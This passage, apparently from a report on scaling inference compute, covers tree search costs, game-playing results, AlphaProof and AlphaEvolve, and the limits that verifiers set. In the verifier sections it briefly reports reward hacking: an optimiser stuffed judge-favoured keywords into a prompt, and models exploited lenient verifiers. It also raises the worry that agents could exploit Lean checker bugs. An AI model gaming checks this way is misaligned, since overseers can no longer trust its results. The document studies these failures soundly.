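If a solution takes d steps and each step offers b options, there are b^d possible paths. With ten options per step, six steps give 10^6 paths, or a million, and 20 steps give 10^20.

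If each step is a 100-token paragraph from the baseline model, which has 100 billion active parameters, one paragraph takes 2 × 10^13 FLOP, a fifth of the compute for a one-shot answer. Paths share their early paragraphs, so the full six-step tree contains about 1.1 million paragraphs and takes 220,000 times the compute of a one-shot answer. The 20-step tree would take 2 × 10^33 FLOP. Generating it would take about 70,000 years on ten million H100s running at 10% of peak, the rate Epoch AI estimates for inference.

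A search program therefore needs a guide, usually a trained model that rates the options at each step. If the guide narrows ten options to two, the 20-step problem has 2^20 paths, again about a million. If it narrows them to 1.5 on average, only about 3,300 paths remain. So a search can still be millionfold after a guide has removed nearly all of the paths.

Narrowing the search is risky because the guide may discard the right option. Suppose only one option at each step leads to a solution, and the guide keeps it 95% of the time. The probability of keeping the solution through all 20 steps is then 0.95^20, or 36%. At 99% per step, it is 82%. Hariri and colleagues point out that once a search has cut every branch leading to a correct answer, more compute can't recover it. Cutting a branch is safe only when a check can prove that it contains no correct answer, and learned scores generally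 can't provide that proof.

### How Monte Carlo tree search spends its budget

Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the strongest Go programs of the 2010s, reduces this risk by starving weak branches of compute without deleting them. It repeats four steps:

1. **Select.** Starting from the current position, follow the highest-scoring move at each point until the path leaves the part of the tree explored so far.
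2. **Expand.** Add the new position and its possible moves to the tree.
3. **Evaluate.** Estimate how good the new position is.
4. **Back up.** Include that estimate in the average for every move along the path.

The score in the first step balances moves that have done well against moves that the search has barely tried. In the version that DeepMind used for Go, the score of a move a is

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

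Q(a) is the average value of the positions reached through the move so far. P(a) is the probability the guide initially assigns to the move. N is the number of visits to the current position, n(a) is the number of those visits that went through this move, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as a move gets more visits.

Here is an example with c = 1 and 100 visits so far, treating values as chances of winning:

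| Move | P | Visits | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 80 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.2 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.3 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

C has the worst average, but the search picks it because five visits are weak evidence against a move that the guide rated fairly highly. If the next three positions reached through C each have a value of 0.10, C's average drops to 0.29 and its bonus to 0.34, for a score of 0.63, and the search goes back to A. When the budget runs out, the program typically plays the move with the most visits.

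An older formula, which Hariri and colleagues also describe, leaves out P, so the search tries every option once before comparing them. That works for a game with a few dozen legal moves. But a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, so without P to guide it, the search would use up its whole budget on the first token.

### A paragraph costs millions of board positions

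The compute a search uses is the number of nodes it visits times the average compute per node, where a node is one position or one unfinished answer. Comparing searches by node count alone can be very misleading, because compute per node varies enormously.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) gives about 4.1 million FLOP per node for one small network that plays the board game Hex. Generating a 100-token paragraph with the baseline model takes about five million times as much, or 2 × 10^13 FLOP. The search also has to score the paragraph. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) counts a step twice if scoring it requires another call to the language model, assuming that writing and scoring take about the same compute. Counted this way, a node containing one paragraph takes 4 × 10^13 FLOP.

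| Node | FLOP per node | Nodes in a budget of 10^20 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Hex position, small network | 4.1 × 10^6 | 24 trillion |
| 100-token paragraph, written and scored | 4 × 10^13 | 2.5 million |
| Full attempt of 56,000 tokens, unscored | 1.1 × 10^16 | about 9,000 |

The budget in the last column is a million times the one-shot baseline. The full attempt is as long as the average o3 sample on ARC-AGI, and its compute is calculated for a model the size of the baseline model.

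These figures assume that the system caches the text leading up to each node. Without caching, rereading the path from the beginning twenty paragraphs into a solution takes ten times as much compute as writing and scoring the next paragraph. *TSLM* (Kim, Doo and Seo, 2026) avoids this repetition in another way, by training a language model on complete search trees, including the failed branches, so that it can branch within a single generation without recomputing the shared beginning.

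Search can also be slow. Writing 2.5 million paragraphs one after another at 100 tokens per second takes 29 days. Running a thousand nodes at once would be faster, but Monte Carlo tree search uses the results from earlier nodes to choose the next one, so it would have to choose most of the thousand with less information. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey of these methods, lists limited parallelism among their weaknesses.

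### What search added in Go

Much of the case for search comes from games, where researchers can turn the search off and measure how much worse the system plays. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, introduced in 2017, learned Go entirely by playing against itself. It combined tree search with a neural network that suggested moves and estimated who would win.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al.) rated the same trained network with and without search on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning. Without search, the network played its first choice and scored 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. With five seconds of search per move on four of Google's TPU chips, it scored 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

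A lead of 2,130 Elo points means the network with search would lose only about one game in 200,000 to the same network without it. During training, 1,600 simulations took about 0.4 seconds, so five seconds would allow about 20,000, though the final network was larger and may have managed fewer. Since the network alone evaluates one position per move, search used perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 times more compute per move and gained roughly 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase.

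This is probably the clearest demonstration that search can make a good model far better. But the network had to be good first, and it came from 40 days of training and 29 million games of self-play. Those games also used search, which found better moves than the network would have chosen alone, and the network learned to imitate them.

### Poker: seconds of search against a larger strategy

Noam Brown (not the Brown of *Large Language Monkeys*), who later worked on OpenAI's o1, made a similar comparison in poker. Earlier poker programs computed a strategy in advance and followed it during play. The full game is too large for this, so programmers grouped similar hands into "buckets" and treated each bucket's hands alike. Bigger models had more buckets, and Brown recalls in *RL for LLMs* (2026), slides for a Stanford course, that the annual computer poker competition became a contest over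 model size. His own program, Claudico, still lost to four professionals in 2015.

Its successor, Libratus, also searched during play and beat top professionals in 2017. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes the method. The program starts from a coarse strategy computed in advance, then solves a more detailed model of the rest of the hand when play reaches a particular situation. Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability, which is how much a perfect opponent could win, in thousandths of a big blind (a standard forced bet) per hand.

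| Simplified game | 200 buckets, no search | Most buckets tested, no search | 200 buckets, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop hold'em | 88.7 | 9.1 (30,000 buckets) | 9.6 |
| Large flop hold'em | 283.7 | 41.4 (30,000 buckets) | 49.1 |
| Turn hold'em | 684.6 | 345.5 (20,000 buckets) | 113.3 |

In the flop games, adding search helped nearly as much as using 150 times as many buckets. In turn hold'em, it helped far more than using 100 times as many.

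Brown gave a much larger figure in a 2024 TED talk, where he said that 20 seconds of thinking in a poker hand helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Extrapolating from Brown and Sandholm's turn hold'em results gives a figure of that order. Going from 200 to 20,000 buckets roughly halved exploitability, while search reduced it sixfold. If each further hundredfold increase also halved it, matching the search would take about 180,000 times as many buckets.

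That extrapolation can't be taken very literally. Turn hold'em has about 55 million card situations for each sequence of bets, only 280,000 times the original 200 buckets. Near that limit, almost every situation would have its own bucket and the error from grouping hands would disappear, so the trend can't continue. The 100,000-fold figure also describes how much larger a precomputed strategy would have to be, not how much more compute the search used. A few seconds of search takes a modest amount of compute.

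Brown and Sandholm also show that search can make play much worse. In poker, the best play in one part of the game depends on what the opponent could have won elsewhere, so a program can't safely solve one part in isolation. The simplest version of their method assumes that the opponent has followed the precomputed strategy up to that point. It usually worked well, but in large flop hold'em with 30,000 buckets it raised exploitability from 41.4 to 396.8.

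### Hex: an exchange rate between training and search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far training can replace search. Jones used AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, to train about 200 small networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. On the largest, Jones tested snapshots of the networks with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes.

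In Hex, a program trained with ten times more compute could play equally well with about 15 times less search compute. At that rate, about 200 times more training would let a program play as well without search as it previously did with 512 nodes. Replacing a million nodes would take about 130,000 times more training, though this extrapolates far beyond what Jones tested. Playing strength in Hex is also capped at perfect play, which the best programs matched.

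Training and search compute seem to trade off almost evenly, but as in Snell and colleagues' comparison, which option uses less compute overall depends on how heavily the model is used. Suppose the original training took T compute, and ten times more training reduces the compute for each move from 15s to s. The extra training uses 9T and saves 14s per move, so it takes about 0.64 × T/s moves to recoup the extra compute. For one hard problem, the extra training almost never reduces total compute. Jones's intuitive explanation is that search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play across all positions.

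Jones also found that strength rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute, before levelling off at perfect play. At the exchange rate, that is about 425 points per tenfold increase in search, close to the rough figure for AlphaGo Zero. The match may be a coincidence, since the two games differ greatly in size. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), which fitted scaling laws to Connect Four and Pentago, warns that these laws may not hold for Go, chess or shogi, where players have far more moves to choose from.

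### Why text is harder to search than a board

The result from games most likely to carry over is that a good model can gain a great deal from more work on the problem at hand, with each tenfold increase in work bringing a further gain. The size of the gains probably doesn't carry over. Elo measures the chance of beating an opponent, so a program can gain 500 points by being slightly less wrong than its rival in every position, whereas a mathematical proof has to be correct.

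Games also provide several things that ordinary reasoning lacks. The rules define every legal move, a program can work out the next position with very little compute, and the final score determines who won. In Latent Space's interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025), Brown explains that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Self-play has no equivalent guarantee in mathematics or writing.

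The approach doesn't always work, even in games. In The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, Brown recalls that learning from scratch failed in the video game StarCraft, probably because players have so many possible actions. He also told Latent Space that the search methods used in poker don't work in Stratego. A player's two hidden cards in Texas hold'em allow only 1,326 combinations, while Stratego hides up to 40 pieces.

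DeepSeek ran into these differences when it tried to apply AlphaGo Zero's approach to language. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on the R1 model, lists this among its unsuccessful attempts. The developers had the model break its answers into marked steps, ran Monte Carlo tree search over those steps guided by a trained value model, and trained both models on the results. They hoped to repeat this cycle, as AlphaGo Zero did.

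The paper gives two main reasons for the failure. First, text branches far more than chess does. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, while a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^10 two-token continuations. The developers limited how far the search could extend each node, but the search then tended to settle on mediocre solutions. Second, they couldn't train a reliable value model, and its errors affected every step of the search.

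DeepSeek reported that tree search can improve answers when a good value model is already available, but that the company's attempt to make the search and the model keep improving each other failed. People sometimes cite this as proof that tree search doesn't work for language models, but the finding is narrower. R1 instead learned to write long chains of reasoning from rewards on its final answers, which doesn't require scoring the steps in between.

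### Does a tree beat a long chain at equal compute?

The 2026 experiments found little advantage in explicit search, though most were small. *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested two tree searches on school and competition mathematics, using Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. When the larger model used one of these, Monte Carlo tree search, with 3,000 tokens per problem, it failed to complete an answer on 74% of 500 competition problems, because the search spread its tokens over too many unfinished attempts. With 10,000 tokens, it still failed on 31%.

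The other method, which merged branches that looked similar, had the opposite problem. It completed answers sooner but used only about 2,000 tokens on average, whether it was allowed 3,000 or 10,000. On a set of 1,319 school problems, the smaller model ran out of branches on 1,308 because merging had discarded branches it could have explored with the remaining compute. Its accuracy was 24%, compared with 28% for the Monte Carlo search.

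Better rules for dividing the budget may help. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) argues that accuracy should rise with the search budget, and it adapts two techniques from game search for this purpose. One, sequential halving, gives every candidate the same small budget, drops the lower-scoring half, and doubles the budget for each survivor. Repeating this reduces sixteen candidates to one in four rounds that use equal compute. A candidate therefore cannot take the whole budget because of a lucky early score.

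Whether to search deeply or broadly also depends on the model. According to *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026), deep search with light feedback suits models tuned to follow instructions, while broad sampling suits base models, which haven't had that tuning and vary more between attempts. If a model's attempts vary a lot, tree search needs strong feedback on every step.

These experiments used far less compute than a millionfold budget would allow. Generating ten thousand tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 1.6 × 10^14 FLOP, less than twice the one-shot baseline. Mahila and colleagues also compared the two trees with each other but not with a model trained for long reasoning. It is still unknown how a tree, a long chain and a team of agents would rank at frontier scale if given equal compute.

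An older comparison by Snell and colleagues at least held the number of generated answers equal. It tested beam search, which keeps only the highest-scoring unfinished answers at each step, against picking the best of many complete answers. Beam search did better with small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew and it often fell behind, which weakens the case for giving it enormous budgets. This happened partly because beam search found answers that fooled the scoring model.

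If parallel sampling is faster than a long chain but less efficient, as Brown also says in the slides, the most efficient approach is to run a single chain for as long as it keeps improving, and to add parallel work when the wait becomes too long. A long chain can also contain a kind of search, since reasoning models often try an approach and backtrack when it fails. The program outside the model then has no tree to manage, but the model still uses compute to write out every dead end and to reread it at each later token.

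### AlphaProof searches with an exact checker

Search has done much better in settings that resemble games. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, for example, writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean either rejects a step or returns exactly what remains to be proved. This gives the search precise rules and definite endings, which ordinary text lacks.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) describes a system that combines a network of about 3 billion parameters with an AlphaZero-style tree search. The network suggests proof steps and estimates how far the proof is from completion, and the search uses both. Increasing the search from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours per problem, a factor of 360, raised the share of problems solved by more than 10 percentage points. That is about 4 points per tenfold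 increase in compute, similar to what the o3 preview gained on ARC-AGI.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof uses more compute. It generates many variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalisations, and trains on them before returning to the original. After people translated the five non-geometry problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad into Lean, AlphaProof solved three of them, spending up to three days on a problem.

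One of the published settings for this stage uses 50 TPU-days per problem. If each TPU sustains 10^14 FLOP/s, about the rate that Epoch AI estimates for an H100 during inference, then:

- 2 TPU-minutes are about 10^16 FLOP, or 120 times the baseline;
- 12 TPU-hours are about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, or 43,000 times;
- 50 TPU-days are about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, or 4 million times.

The assumed rate could easily be wrong by a factor of a few, but the largest setting would still use around a million times the baseline compute or more. It is less clear whether this compute counts as inference, because most of it goes into further training, which the usual definition excludes, but AlphaProof does all of that training to answer a single question. The distinction hardly matters to anyone who has to supply the chips.

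### AlphaEvolve searches through programs

A search can also improve a complete answer instead of building one step by step. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, starts with a complete program, has language models suggest changes, and runs each new version to score it. It keeps a varied collection of good programs to draw on in the next round. This suits problems where a better solution is easy to measure. Novikov and colleagues report in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that the system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best general method.

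FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier program search, used millions of samples from a language model, whereas Novikov and colleagues say that thousands are enough for AlphaEvolve. Brown describes the general effect in the interview with The Transcript Desk, saying that a million monkeys at typewriters would eventually produce something useful, but a model with a better sense of what looks promising gets there much sooner.

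Fewer samples don't necessarily mean less compute, though. Five thousand proposals of 10,000 tokens each would take about 10^19 FLOP on the baseline model, or 100,000 times a one-shot answer. AlphaEvolve can also test each candidate more thoroughly. FunSearch allowed at most 20 minutes on one processor, while Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 compute-hours evaluating a new solution. If a thousand candidates each got that much testing on accelerators sustaining 10^14 FLOP/s, the tests alone would take 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 360 million times the baseline. A real run should need much less, because early tests that use little compute remove most weak candidates, but the language model may still account for only a small part of the compute in a search like this.

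### When search reaches a million times the baseline

For a tree of scored paragraphs, the multiplier depends mainly on the solution's length and how many options the guide leaves open at each step. The table shows the average number of options per step that would use up a given budget if the search explored all of them.

| Compute multiplier | Paragraph nodes | Options per step, 20 steps | Options per step, 50 steps |
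|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 2,500 | 1.4 | 1.12 |
| 10^6 | 2.5 million | 2.0 | 1.30 |
| 10^9 | 2.5 billion | 2.9 | 1.51 |

A search using a thousand times the baseline compute is enough when the guide usually leaves only one option open at each step. Over 20 steps, leaving two options open at each step raises compute to a million times the baseline, and leaving three open raises it past a billion. Longer solutions are much more sensitive to the number of options left open. Over 50 steps, going from 1.12 options per step to 1.30 turns a thousandfold search into a millionfold one.

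The same sensitivity makes search compute hard to forecast, because a modest improvement in the guide can remove most of the tree. Brown told Latent Space that a model also needs a certain level of ability before extra thinking helps at all, just as a pigeon won't get better at chess however long it thinks. Million-node searches therefore make sense for problems where the guide is good enough to keep the right path open but too weak to identify it early.

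As with repeated attempts, the answer also has to be recognisable and worth what it costs to find. At Fable 5.2's output price, writing 2.5 million paragraphs costs $10,000 before any scoring, and writing 2.5 billion costs $10 million. Formal proofs and program optimisation can meet all of these conditions. Their nodes are also larger, so a search needs far fewer of them to use the same amount of compute. About 9,000 attempts as long as o3's would use a million times the baseline compute, as would roughly 12 days on a single TPU at the rate assumed for AlphaProof.

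## How far does the ability to check answers set the limit?

A search that produces a million candidate answers still has to return one. If nothing can recognise the right answer, the extra candidates mostly make it harder to pick out, and voting rarely selects a correct answer that the model reaches only occasionally. So the amount of compute worth using on a problem depends on the verifier, and verifiers differ in how often they accept wrong answers and how long a check takes.

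| Verifier | Example | How a wrong answer gets through | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Lean proof checker | The formal statement differs from the intended one, or the checker has a bug | Seconds to hours |
| Partial | Software tests | No test covers the mistake | Seconds to minutes |
| Learned | A language model's judgement | The answer looks convincing | Seconds to minutes |
| Physical | Laboratory experiment, clinical trial | The result is a fluke or doesn't carry over to real use | Days to years |

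### Ten wrong answers for every right one

Suppose one candidate answer in 10,000 is right, and the verifier accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in 1,000. Out of a million candidates, 100 right answers and about 1,000 wrong ones pass, so an accepted answer has a 9% chance of being right. With 100 million candidates, 10,000 right answers and about 100,000 wrong ones pass, and the chance is still 9%.

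In general, let p be the chance that a candidate is right, t the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Then

share of accepted answers that are right = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

The number of candidates doesn't appear in this formula. It matters only for whether the verifier accepts anything at all. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the accuracy of a system that generates N candidates and submits one of the accepted answers at random:

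accuracy = share of accepted answers that are right × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here s is the chance that a candidate, right or wrong, passes the check, about 0.0011 in the example. Accuracy rises from 6% with 1,000 candidates to 9% with 10,000, and it is still 9% with a million or more.

For nine out of ten accepted answers to be right, f has to be about a ninth of p, or one in 90,000 in this example. But a budget of a million attempts is mainly useful when p is around one in a million, and then the verifier can accept only about one in every nine million wrong answers. Confirming this rate with 95% confidence would be hard, because the verifier would have to reject about 27 million wrong answers in a row.

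Rejecting right answers does less damage than accepting wrong ones. If an exact verifier misses half of the correct proofs, perhaps because it runs out of time, the search needs twice as many attempts on average, but every proof the verifier accepts is still correct.

### Programs that passed the wrong tests

The best-known experiment on this ceiling is in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). It used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems with a few tests each, and extended versions of both with many more tests. The original tests served as the verifier, and the extended tests determined whether a program was correct. Each model wrote 50 programs per MBPP problem and at least 200 per HumanEval problem.

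Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the extended tests more often. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but converted decimals to integers, which the original tests didn't catch because they contained only integers. For several weak models, the passing programs were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so resampling couldn't have raised those models to GPT-4o's level, even with unlimited attempts.

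Stroebl and colleagues also included a penalty for accepting a wrong program, since a hidden bug can do more harm than having no program. When that penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even with free compute. Models solve the easy problems within a few attempts, and a program that passes on the remaining hard problems is more likely to be wrong.

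These results come from 2024 models on simple tasks, and most of the effect came from problems with poor tests. At lower costs, the best number of attempts was also much higher for some models. But the ceiling follows from the arithmetic, so it applies to newer models too. Iyengar adds that when stronger models write wrong programs, those programs are more likely to pass the tests. Stronger models write fewer wrong programs, so their accepted answers can still be better overall. But a test suite good enough for one generation may be too weak for the next.

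### Judges with the same blind spots

Two independent verifiers would nearly solve the problem in the first example. If each accepts one wrong answer in 1,000, both accept only one in a million, and about one wrong answer gets through for every 100 right ones. But if the second verifier also accepts a third of the wrong answers that the first accepts, more than 300 wrong answers get through for every 100 right ones.

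Language models used as judges look more like the second case. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fooled at least six of eight judges. Adding judges can even lower the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose half the candidates are right, and each judge accepts a right answer 90% of the time. The same third of the wrong answers fool each judge 80% of the time, and the rest fool none. With one judge, 77% of accepted answers are right. With a very large panel voting by majority, every right answer passes, but so does that third of the wrong answers, and the share falls to 75%. Real judges showed this kind of loss on MATH-500 but not on GPQA's science questions.

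A model that grades its own work has the same problem, since whatever made it write a wrong answer may also make it approve that answer. It can also reject correct answers, as R1-32B did when it double-checked its work on the AIME.

Many systems use a learned score and submit the candidate that ranks highest. Accuracy can then fall as the number of candidates grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows the typical pattern, in which results improve and then get worse, and notes that scoring models tend to favour certain formatting and other surface features. Iyengar explains the pattern mathematically. As the number of candidates grows, accuracy approaches the share of right answers among the candidates with the very highest scores. If only a fifth of those are right, accuracy approaches 20%, however well the scores work in the middle of the range.

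The same thing happens outside language. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that in models that control robots, selecting from larger samples increasingly favoured actions whose predicted scores were too high. Choosing randomly among the high-scoring actions, with better odds for those with higher scores, helped only modestly.

An optimiser can also exploit a judge's biases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that was improving an agent's prompt and found that the judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords. The program changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with boilerplate containing those words, which raised the score without improving the explanations. The developers had tuned another judge on 15 code directories until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but it agreed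 only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

Learned judges can still be useful if someone measures their errors first. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters against verifiers with known faults. The models exploited the lenient verifiers, while the strict ones only weakened the training signal. The one language-model judge used in these training runs worked acceptably after passing an exact audit on held-out examples. The result may not carry over directly to a large search, because the models were small and training gives a model far more opportunity to exploit a judge than sampling does.

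### Can models build better verifiers?

The best counterargument is that the verifier can be improved. Models can write more tests, run code to check a calculation, or translate a claim into a language that a computer can check. *T1* (2025) used tools to filter out wrong solutions from small models before choosing a final answer. It also proved that a more accurate verifier always improves the result in a simple two-answer case.

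Mathematics has gone furthest in this direction. When an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, former medallists had to grade its written proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that in August 2026 OpenAI released results on ten open problems, all with Lean certificates. Mathematicians can now also check their own papers this way, and *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions for doing so with a subscription to a frontier model.

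Very few open problems come with an easy check. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), most require a proof of a general statement, whereas a short program can usually check only a specific object, such as a counterexample. These programs can also be unreliable. In July 2026, the maintainers of one benchmark removed two problems because the verifiers "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity".

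Without formal proofs, experts have to check the answers. *FrontierMath Erdős* describes an evaluation of written proofs that needed 30 referees for 39 submissions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which a model screened 700 conjectures listed as open and experts then judged those that remained. They counted 13 as addressed, eight of which already had solutions in the literature. Experts couldn't review a million candidates this way.

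### What a Lean check establishes

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, explains why "checked in Lean" can mean less than it seems to. Its first test is whether the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. The post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Around 38 of the 290 theorems OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said it did.

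Reading the statement can take a lot of work. Xena reports that a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and that nobody is known to have checked them all carefully. But people have to check a statement only once, however many candidate proofs the search tries. If they miss a mistake in it, a bigger search may just find a proof of the wrong statement sooner.

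The checker can also have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became good at finding such bugs in 2026, which raised the worry that an agent might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner hadn't seen an agent do this without being told to. Lean's developers and users responded by writing more checkers, 36 at the latest count. Breitner's own, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem.

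This was tested in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. The checking took very little compute. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one checker finished in about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and another, con-leche, in under four minutes on 64.

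DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object that none of this produces mathematical knowledge, because a theorem becomes knowledge only once people have read, criticised and absorbed it. They describe OpenAI's October release of 722 papers as pollution that uses up scarce human attention. The Lean experts Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) share part of this worry. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, they write that many of the written and formal versions in that release differ, and that a formal proof nobody uses isn't worth much. But they also say that Lean left little doubt about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, even though the written proof is mostly incomprehensible. The objection is therefore a weak argument that search can't find true theorems, but a stronger one that demand will be limited, because few people will keep paying for proofs that nobody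 has time to read.

### Checking can cost more than finding

Running a Lean checker takes little compute, but writing the formal proof takes a lot. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) estimated the compute behind recent AI results in mathematics. The last column compares the means with the one-shot baseline of 10^14 FLOP.

| | Problems | Mean FLOP | Range | Mean cost | Multiple of one-shot answer |
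|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the solution | 9 | 2.7 × 10^19 | 1.6 × 10^18 to 8.0 × 10^19 | $110 | 270,000 |
| Formalising it in Lean | 49 | 2.3 × 10^20 | 2.5 × 10^18 to 2.0 × 10^21 | $940 | 2.3 million |

On these averages, formalising a solution takes about 8.5 times as much compute as finding it, and formalising alone takes more than a million times the baseline. The ratio is very rough because the two rows cover different sets of problems, the ranges overlap, and Binder had to work from proxies because the labs publish so little. The averages also leave out extreme cases such as Navier–Stokes. According to *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, an account of OpenAI's figures by the technology company noze, finding that proof took 88 hours and formalising it took 17.

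Formalisation has become extremely cheap by human standards. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* quotes a 2005 estimate of 40 working hours per page of an undergraduate textbook. The post assumes that research is 20 times harder to formalise, which gives 132,800 hours for OpenAI's 166-page paper, and concludes that the cost has fallen by four orders of magnitude. The exact factor means little because it compares hours of human work with elapsed time. But the formalisation's $940 cost is roughly that of a week of someone's time, which by the 2005 estimate was enough for one textbook page.

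The cost also depends on when the checking happens. Formalising only the final answer adds $940 on average, but formalising each of a thousand candidates would cost nearly $1 million. Avigad and colleagues expect models to write formal proofs as they work, as AlphaProof already does when it searches, so that Lean can reject bad steps early.

Learned judges also use inference compute. If each judge writes as much text as the candidate it reads, using eight judges raises the compute per candidate about ninefold. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) found that judges that only output a score are more practical at realistic compute budgets than judges that write out their reasoning.

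### Which fields could use a very large budget?

A program can check answers in pure mathematics wherever someone can state the problem formally. It can also verify circuits, check software that has a complete specification, and score solutions to optimisation problems if it can measure their quality directly, as AlphaEvolve requires. The range of checkable problems is growing as people formalise more subjects. Lean's website lists new libraries for statistics and economic theory, although Lean can show only that an economic theorem follows from its assumptions, not that the assumptions fit a real economy.

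Most software is partly checkable, because its tests cover only part of what users want. Better tests would justify more attempts, but a million attempts against an ordinary test suite would mostly produce more programs that pass the tests without doing everything users want. Essays, business strategy and legal advice are worse candidates for huge compute budgets, because the available judges are people and models. People are slow, and a large enough search will find bad answers that the models rate highly.

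In drug discovery and materials science, the final check is an experiment. As noze points out, more tokens don't shorten a clinical trial. But they can help a laboratory choose better candidates to test, even with the poor verifier from the first example. A laboratory that tested candidates at random would need about 10,000 experiments per success. If it tested only the candidates that pass the verifier's screen, it would need about 11.

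But a laboratory that can run 100 experiments a year needs only about 91,000 candidates to fill its schedule, and it can expect around nine of those experiments to succeed. If it generated a million candidates, more than 90% of the candidates that passed the screen would go untested. To get more successes from the same 100 experiments, it would need a more accurate screen, such as a simulation that rules out most of the failing compounds before anyone makes them.

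## What would simulation-based reasoning demand?

Screening compounds by simulation is one thing Huang could have meant by "simulation-based" models. The term, which he left undefined, fits at least three kinds of work:

- planning with a world model, a neural network that predicts what happens after an action;
- running a numerical simulator of physics or chemistry as a tool;
- simulating people or organisations, with a language-model agent playing each person.

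Statisticians also speak of simulation-based inference, but they mean estimating a model's unknown parameters by comparing simulated data with real data.

The same formula gives the compute required for all three. A rollout is one simulated course of events, run from a starting point to see how it ends.

compute = candidates × rollouts per candidate × steps per rollout × compute per step

The candidates are the plans or designs under comparison. If chance affects the outcome, each candidate needs several rollouts, because a bad plan can succeed once by luck. If the baseline language model runs the simulation and describes each step in 100 tokens, a step takes 2 × 10^13 FLOP with caching, the same as writing one paragraph in a tree search.

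| | Small simulation | Large simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate plans | 50 | 1,000 |
| Rollouts per candidate | 10 | 100 |
| Steps per rollout | 10 | 100 |
| Simulated steps in total | 5,000 | 10 million |
| Total FLOP | 10^17 | 2 × 10^20 |
| Compute multiplier | 1,000 | 2 million |

The large simulation uses 2,000 times more compute than the small one but can take only 10 times longer, because rollouts can run in parallel. At 100 tokens per second, and with enough chips, the small simulation takes 10 seconds and the large one takes 100. The steps within a rollout usually have to run one after another, a limit that *Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) tries to remove.

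Compute per step varies far more than this example suggests, from around 10^9 FLOP for a small robot world model to over 10^12 for some detailed fluid simulations.

### Planning with a learned model

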